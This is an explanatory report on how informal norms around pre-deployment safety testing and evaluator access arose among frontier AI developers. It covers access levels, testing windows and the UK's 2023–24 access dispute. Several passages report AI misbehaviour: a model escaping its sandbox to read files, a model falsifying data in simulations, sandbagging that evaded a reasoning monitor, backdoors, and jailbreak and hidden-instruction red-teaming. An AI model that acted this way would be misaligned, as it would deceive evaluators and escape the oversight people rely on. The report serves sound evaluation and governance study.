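# How informal norms on pre-deployment safety testing and evaluation access arise among frontier AI developers

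## The companies, the testers and the tests

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before the leading ones release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They often give outside testers access to the unreleased model too, and at launch they publish a document describing the results. This testing is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. It became common between about 2023 and 2025, when hardly any law required it.

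### Who counts as a frontier developer

There is no official list of frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. In late 2026 the leading companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also train large models and have published policies on dangerous capabilities, but it is arguable which of them are within that one-year limit at any given time. Chinese companies such as Z.ai also compete at the frontier. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and test it without asking. Questions about who gets access mostly concern closed models, which stay on the developer's servers.

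The main reason there are so few of these companies is money. Training a model at this level takes huge numbers of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, and researchers whom few employers can afford. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) gives an idea of the scale: Anthropic, worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion, and many of the British government's testers had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The frontier is defined by the most capable current models, so a company that trains an excellent model and then stops spending drops off it within a year or so.

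### From the end of training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Its testing is easy to trace because one of its outside testers published the dates.

Training produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that staff can run, which the developer's own teams then test. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described the usual order in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In the first stage, the developer measures whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer moves to a second stage, in which it adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. Outside testers can contribute to either stage.

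OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows roughly this order. The "preparedness assessment", OpenAI's name for its check on biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, comes after a section on internal deployment and before the safeguards. The outside dates come mainly from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
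|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the unreleased model |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, now candidates for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model and publishes the system card |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its cyber tests of the model |
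| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary of its findings |

The preliminary findings had a visible effect. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can also run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. SecureBio switched the classifiers off and asked the model for help evading biosecurity screening. An early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version, probably one of the launch candidates of 6 November, that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have had some protection without this change, but only from the classifiers.

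### Internal use and public release

In pre-deployment evaluation, "deployment" means release to customers or the public. A developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks before then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, dated 9 November 2026, describes how the models helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during pre-release testing. METR, a non-profit evaluator, dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the public could use it.

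The gap matters because a test just before public launch comes too late for risks that arise earlier. A model can misbehave inside the company or be stolen, and Brundage and colleagues point out that developers might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

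Developers can also limit who has access to a released model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos only to organisations it has vetted for work in those fields. Anthropic withheld the first Mythos model, announced in April 2026, from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks.

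### System cards and safety frameworks

This report refers throughout to safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a policy, published in advance by a developer, that says which test results will trigger which safeguards. A system card, also called a model card, comes out with a particular model and reports its capabilities, its test results, its safeguards and how the developer applied the framework. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, for example, sorts its evaluations by whether they bear on a "High" or a "Critical" level of biological capability, two thresholds from the company's framework.

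At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. That is eight fewer than the number that had agreed to, but still more companies than most people would place at the frontier.

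System cards can include unflattering findings. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. It also wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. But system cards have no common format, and each developer chooses what to include. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often omit how a test was done and sometimes don't name the outside testers.

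### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates how much harm a model could help cause if someone competent tried to get the most out of it. Testers often work with the safeguards off because a model with safeguards may refuse a task it is able to do, and a clever attacker may find a way around the refusal.

Testers usually measure models against human skill. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In 2023, models managed apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. In 2025, they began completing expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years or more. By spring 2026, the institute was using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

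The AI Security Institute's hardest test by the end of the year was Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network, on which the model plays the attacker. Designers of ranges often plant a weakness for the attacker to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no planted route in, whose design had been through a security review. The model has to find and exploit a weakness by itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute also reported that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The safeguards were off, so a member of the public might not be able to get the model to do the same.

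The lack of a planted weakness addresses a persistent concern about whether such tests measure the right ability. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether hacking exercises measure real offensive ability or skill at puzzles, and whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A high score on the wrong test can cause needless alarm, but a low score is worse if it wrongly reassures people.

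Some evaluations instead examine a model's inclinations, such as a tendency to deceive users or to behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on outside tests of this kind by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

### The outside evaluators

Few organisations can do this work. Five come up again and again, three private and two governmental.

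METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit funded by donations. It specialises in how far models can work on their own, especially on AI research. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement in which METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR 2026). Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. Philanthropic grants paid for its early work. SecureBio, an American non-profit that also relies heavily on grants, covers biology. No statute gives any of the three a right to see a model. They get access through contracts, which are usually confidential, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

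The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. According to The New York Times, it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, which makes it one of the largest bodies of its kind. It has no regulatory power, and AISI wrote in October 2026 that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Its researchers receive no information about how developers train their top models. AISI depends on developers' consent, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both companies might stop supplying it with new models.

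Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has a part in the White House's voluntary framework for testing models before deployment. The White House had still not published that framework in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

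None of the five can order a developer to hand over a model, and none can stop a release. But the two government bodies, unlike the private ones, are part of governments that could one day legislate.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What an evaluator can find depends on what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to the model:

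- With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also gets a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all the internal calculations and retrain the model to see what else it can do.

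An evaluator who can only question a model has black-box access, even if the model has no safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and most of those used the same version as the public.

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate parts of access, and a developer can give much of one and little of the other. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model and read its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its assessment mainly on that information and on what it knew of earlier models, and used its own tests to complement them. An evaluator that works this way has to trust much of what the developer tells it.

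### Why the practice is puzzling

Each round of outside testing takes staff time to set up and supervise. It may also expose trade secrets, and a long evaluation can delay a launch. The developers are rivals, and each has reason to release its models before the others do. A less careful developer can skip outside testing and make similar claims about safety.

Even so, the leading developers came to test for much the same dangers, under frameworks with much the same structure, and to admit several of the same evaluators. The law cannot explain most of this. SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, passed more than a year after the Seoul promises and was only about a year old when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how the state was implementing it. As late as January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires.

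Unlike companies in most other industries, AI developers began letting testers in before a law or a major disaster made them do it. American drug makers had to seek approval before selling a new medicine only after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. According to Brundage and colleagues, industry leaders themselves campaigned for the federal law of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would never reach their full commercial potential unless the government made them safer.

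## What makes a testing practice an informal norm

When rival companies all do the same thing though no law requires it, they may be following a shared rule, or each may find it useful for its own reasons. The difference affects how long the practice will last. A developer that tests its models only to avoid an embarrassing launch will keep testing regardless of what its rivals do, but one that tests partly because its rivals do, and because it would be criticized otherwise, may stop once a rival stops without consequences.

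### Six reasons to hand over a model

Suppose a developer gives the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a new model three weeks before launch, as it did with the previous one. At least six things could explain this.

| Explanation | Why the developer does it | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | It finds the results useful, whatever its rivals do | It loses the results |
| Convention | The others do it this way, and matching them is convenient | It mostly inconveniences itself |
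| Social norm | It expects the others to do it and to object if it doesn't | It faces criticism and loses standing |
| Voluntary commitment | It made a written public promise | Critics can accuse it of breaking its word, but no court will enforce the promise as such |
| Contract | It signed a legally binding agreement with AISI | AISI can go to court |
| Law | The state requires it of every such company | The state can punish it |

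*Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky, 2003) uses a borrowed example of two similar-looking actions to distinguish habits from norms. People take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but they take off their hats in church because there is a rule and others will disapprove if they break it.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions the usual example of a convention, driving on one side of the road. Once everyone else drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right, so the convention needs little enforcement. External testing is different because a developer might do best by launching early while all its rivals tested carefully, and convenience alone won't remove that temptation.

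Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, and researchers later audited how well they kept them. But written promises aren't necessarily norms, because a company can sign one that nobody expects it to keep. Helmke and Levitsky make a similar point about weak institutions, that everyone ignoring a written rule doesn't necessarily mean an unwritten one has replaced it.

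### Helmke and Levitsky's definition

Helmke and Levitsky define informal institutions as "socially shared rules, usually unwritten" that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. Formal institutions are "openly codified" rules communicated through channels widely accepted as official.

They considered two other ways to separate formal rules from informal ones. The first was to count the state's rules as formal and society's as informal, but officials have unwritten rules of their own. This matters for AI testing because AISI is part of a government but relies on cooperation that no statute requires. The second was to count a rule as informal if the parties enforce it among themselves. But mafia bosses enforce rules on other people, and few scholars would call those rules formal.

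The definition depends on shared expectations, which people can have without sharing values. A chief executive who privately thinks outside testing is a waste of time can still follow a norm of allowing it, as long as she expects her rivals to do the same and her critics to notice if she doesn't.

Voluntary commitments fit the definition of an informal norm awkwardly. They look formal because companies write them down and governments publish them on official websites, but no official body enforces them. It is simplest to treat the text as the commitment and the norm, if there is one, as what the companies expect of one another, which may be more or less than they wrote.

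Helmke and Levitsky sort informal rules by whether the related formal rules work and whether people use the informal rules to pursue goals compatible with the formal ones.

Where the formal rules work, an informal rule can be complementary and fill gaps in them. For example, the US Supreme Court's Rule of Four lets four of the nine justices agree to take up a case. An informal rule can also be accommodating, which means it lets people who dislike a law but can't change it soften its effects while keeping to its letter. For example, the Dutch authorities knowingly leave some laws on soft drugs unenforced.

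Where formal rules are weak, an informal rule may be competing, meaning that people can follow one only by breaking the other. Most civil servants in a study of Ghana believed they would lose standing in their communities if they followed bureaucratic rules instead of finding jobs for their relatives. An informal rule may also be substitutive, achieving what the formal rules were supposed to achieve. In Mexico in the 1990s, the electoral courts had little credibility, so the government and an opposition party settled disputed elections through gentlemen's agreements.

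Outside testing in Britain is closest to the substitutive type. Ministers had no regulator with legal powers to provide what they wanted, so they made arrangements with the companies instead. The fit is imperfect because Britain had never had a formal rule on testing AI models, whereas Mexico's courts existed but failed. If a country legislates, the same practice could become complementary, for example by settling how long testers get when the statute doesn't. It could also become accommodating if companies published the required documents with as little in them as possible and everyone tolerated it.

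Helmke and Levitsky also warn against explaining a rule by its benefits. Outside testing may well make releases safer, and that might help explain why the practice lasts. But explaining how it began requires knowing who wanted it, who lost by it and how they settled the matter.

### Bicchieri's conditions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a more exact account of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She starts from people who know that a rule exists and applies to their situation. The rule is a social norm if enough of them would prefer to follow it on two conditions:

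1. They believe that enough other people follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
2. They believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. She calls this a normative expectation.

A developer's preference for following the practice has to be conditional on its beliefs about others. OpenAI follows a norm if it gives AISI early access because it believes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind do so too and that others would think less of it for refusing, and if it would stop if it lost either belief. If it would give access even if every rival refused and nobody minded, it would be acting on principle or out of self-interest.

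On this account, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. Every developer might be willing to open its models to testers if the others did, but hold back because it believes they won't. Good evidence that others comply might then be enough to change what developers do, whereas a different remedy would be needed if they rejected the rule itself.

Outsiders can't see what a company believes or would prefer, but they can see some of what it does. Three questions help:

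- Does a company that lapses make excuses? "We ran out of time" concedes that there was something it should have done. "That was never our job" doesn't.
- Do its peers object? If rivals who bear the cost of testing say nothing when another company skips it, they may not regard it as a rule.
- Does the practice go on when nobody asks for it? If a company gives access only when a minister is pressing for it, the pressure is probably doing the work.

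Each test can mislead. A company may make excuses to reassure legislators without caring what its rivals think, and rivals may keep quiet because their own record is poor. A practice that continues unprompted might just be a habit, so passing the third test is weak evidence of a norm unless the company also passes one of the others.

### System cards, a week of access and internal use

The case for an informal norm is strongest for publishing a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow, and by making this excuse it conceded that a card was expected. According to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, the lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the eventual card was "minimal" and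 had no real detail on outside evaluations. Their letter is limited evidence of a norm among developers, because they were not developers themselves and relied on a written promise that Google had made at a summit. The stronger evidence is that leading developers published cards for years before any law required them to.

Giving an outside evaluator at least a week with a model is a much weaker candidate for an informal norm. The British announcements of 2023 named no minimum, and in early 2024 companies were still asking how long the tests would take. An evaluator who gets only a few days may well be right to say that the time was too short to find much, but it is hard to accuse the developer of breaking a rule when no minimum has been agreed.

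Testing a model before the developer's own staff use it is, so far, mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues and AISI have both pointed out that risks arise before release. They are arguing for a change in what developers do, rather than accusing one developer of falling short of what the rest already do. In Bicchieri's terms, some people think developers ought to test this early, but developers have little reason to expect it of one another.

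### What Britain announced in 2023

Britain's claim to early access is harder to classify. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release.

The public version was vaguer. On 12 June, Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models, to help with research and safety. He didn't mention release, so a company could have kept the literal promise by giving officials priority in using a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies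 had pledged to share.

TIME reported that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. It first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface and dropped the request. They still worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed to keep no logs. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

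The second announcement came at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

The written text is much weaker than the speech. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants, who included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their models, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so this gave Britain little claim on their models. The text does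 not commit any company to give Britain a model. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave supportive quotations for the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), but neither promised access.

Six days after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for it, gave MPs a stronger account. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before release. He acknowledged that little held them to it: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." He added that detailed access agreements with the three leading companies were still under negotiation because of the commercial and security issues involved.

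### The dispute of 2024

In February, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A company could sincerely agree with that principle without having promised to hand over its next model. A government spokesperson went further and called pre-deployment access "one of the key agreements companies signed up to".

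In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A spokesperson for Meta argued that, as an American company, it should have to comply only with American regulations. Unnamed sources at other companies mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases.

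Critics treated this as a broken promise. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, concluded that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported in *Safety first?* (2024) that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access requested. But the critics disagreed about which companies had made the commitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, while the Center for AI Safety counted Meta among those that had broken it.

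A committee of MPs was more careful, writing that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley and asking the government to name any company that had refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the models covered by the agreement and got no response.

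Others doubted that the companies had made any such promise. Readers of the newsletter said they could find no good source for it, and one reader suspected that the supposed promise was only the Bletchley text. The newsletter's author replied that there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement and that the companies had violated its spirit. He accepted that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments, and he rewrote the opening of the article. He also noted that when reporters asked, the companies had not denied making an agreement.

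Another objection was that Politico had the facts wrong. According to a second-hand account that circulated online, people at the institute and at one of the companies were saying privately that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing unreleased models. Nobody gave details, supposedly because such information was secret. The public record from that spring fits Politico's version better but doesn't rule out the other. In May 2024, AISI wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies since Bletchley. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release.

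### A norm, a promise or a misunderstanding?

The three companies that met Sunak in May 2023 probably made a promise. TIME's account supports this, and none of them is on record as contradicting him, though their silence counts for less because a company negotiating an access agreement with a government has good reason not to correct the prime minister in public. The promise, as announced, had no date and no definition of access, so Anthropic could release Claude 3 without a British test and still maintain that it was working towards one. The case against Meta is weaker still, because it wasn't among the three companies in Sunak's June announcement and the Bletchley text didn't oblige it to do anything for Britain.

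Some misunderstanding was also involved, but it suited both sides. Sunak could announce a success before his officials had worked out what it consisted of. The companies got credit for cooperating and kept control over when they cooperated.

It is hard to find a norm in April 2024. Meta rejected the rule outright. Clark cited a practical difficulty, which is closer to an excuse than a rejection, but the phrase "a nice idea" describes a proposal rather than an existing rule. The public objections came from MPs, journalists and research organisations, not from rival developers. If Google DeepMind was the only company giving access, the others had no reason to expect general compliance, which Bicchieri's first condition requires. The norm could still have existed, with the companies waiting for one another to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic began to comply soon afterwards. TIME reported that the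 institute tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their releases. That would fit a dormant norm, but it would fit equally well if the companies had needed a year to agree terms.

The expectation has grown since then. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) said that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before and some after release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. By asking this, the parliamentarian treated access as normal and its absence as something to explain. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test. Such secrecy makes a norm harder to sustain,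 because rivals and critics can't object to a refusal they never hear about.

Clark's language has also changed. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, quotes him calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. This is evidence of AISI's standing with Anthropic, but it also suggests that developers don't yet feel obliged to give access to governments in general. Access may also depend on more than developers' willingness. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its newest models, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

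## What developers do in practice: who gets access, to what and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for their newest models two days apart, on 1 and 3 September 2026. Both had let outsiders test the models first, but they had not picked the same testers, and the time they allowed ranged from three days to two weeks. Even if developers now expect one another to allow outside testing, that expectation leaves open who should get access, to what and for how long.

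### Who gets access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. According to the card, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research, and three outside firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, tried to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks.

OpenAI described a longer list of testers for GPT-6 Astra. AISI and Apollo Research tested how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or deceive. SecureBio tested it on biology, and Irregular, a security company, tested it on hacking. Gray Swan tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Four private organisations, which OpenAI did not name, looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards.

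A developer that lets an evaluator test one model can refuse it access to the next. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations, after a US government review, so a restricted release doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1.

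### What evaluators can see

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: requests, answers and written reasoning, a version without safety training, and a switch to turn off the safety filters | Basic facts about the training data and the developer's own test results, and more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of what the model can do |
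| AL2 | Grey-box: also further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability of each word in an answer | Also how the developer ran its tests and how it will set up the released model | At least 20 business days | Abilities that ordinary questioning misses, and more exact estimates |
| AL3 | White-box: also the model's internal calculations, and full control over retraining | Also complete internal test reports, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test |

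The proposed levels are AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. These proposals are tied to the wording of the EU's code of practice, which is also the source of the 20 days.

An evaluator with black-box access learns about a model by prompting it repeatedly, and can easily miss rare behaviour. In one of Apollo's simulations, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 500 runs, Apollo would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the model behaves normally until a request contains a particular trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

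Grey-box access helps with the first problem, because an evaluator who can see the probability of each word needs fewer runs to estimate how likely an answer is. It also allows fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. A little fine-tuning may draw a great deal of information about pathogens from a model that otherwise refuses to discuss them. Testing for this matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

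White-box access could reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Evaluators with black-box access can look for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's experiments suggest that this may not work for much longer. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model got wrong on purpose. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. Because OpenAI had instructed the model to sandbag, the experiment isn't evidence that it would do so unprompted, but if it did, an outside evaluator reading its reasoning might well miss it.

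As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence that these methods find more comes from models with open weights. Developers have reasons to be careful, because an outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design even from its word probabilities, and an evaluator that works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that contracts and controlled interfaces can deal with most of these risks, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach".

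Evaluators also need information from the developer to interpret their results. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have used the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) to tell it not to answer. An evaluator who has read the system prompt can check for such an instruction. The least a developer can offer is an assurance without supporting evidence. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to take this on trust.

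In practice, access arrangements rarely match a single level. METR had black-box access to Mythos 5.1, as at AL1. It received more information than AL1 requires in some respects, but had only half the required time. The four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra had grey-box access, because OpenAI's testing interface showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

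A developer can offset some limits on an evaluation, but not all, by giving more access of another kind. Word probabilities let an evaluator reach a reliable estimate in less time, so deeper access can partly offset a short testing window. Extra documents help much less if the evaluator has no time to read them. Information about the training data, however detailed, does not make a backdoor easy to find by asking the model questions.

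### Documented access windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the longest list of access windows, which miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked. The figures below up to April 2026 come from that list, and later ones come from the system cards and SecureBio's own report.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
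|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "a number of weeks" |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took place in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
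| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access four weeks before release, with three weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
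| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

For eight of these fourteen releases, the evaluators had roughly a week or less with the main model. Access periods haven't steadily lengthened. METR's grew from six days with o1-preview to several weeks with GPT-5, then fell to about two weeks. AISI had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

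GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose access window might satisfy even AL1. METR received access on 10 July 2025, four weeks (20 business days) before release. But it evaluated the model for only three of those weeks, and miclchen notes that it is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access.

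Google appears once in miclchen's list, with an old and imprecise figure, although it has let outsiders test later models, including Gemini 3. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers don't appear. The list includes only models with a stated or approximate testing duration, so a missing company may have allowed no outside testing, allowed it without publishing the length, or published a figure that miclchen missed. In January 2026 the British government declined to provide this information for xAI and Meta.

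Once the weights of an open model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are released, anyone can examine them for as long as they like, with more access than any closed developer is known to have given an outside evaluator. But the developer can't take the model back if someone finds something alarming, so the access window before release still matters.

### Why days of access are a poor measure

The record makes companies that disclose less look better. Many models had outside testing of unknown length, as miclchen points out, and the table omits them. It would also omit a developer that gave evaluators two days and never disclosed it. Anthropic has some of the shortest windows in the table partly because it published them.

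The figures also measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and testing of GPT-4o began about two and a half months before launch. These periods are longer than those in the table, but they cover whole testing programmes, and OpenAI did not state how long any individual tester had. Reported figures can differ even for a single evaluation. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR three weeks, which may be the same period if OpenAI counted only working days.

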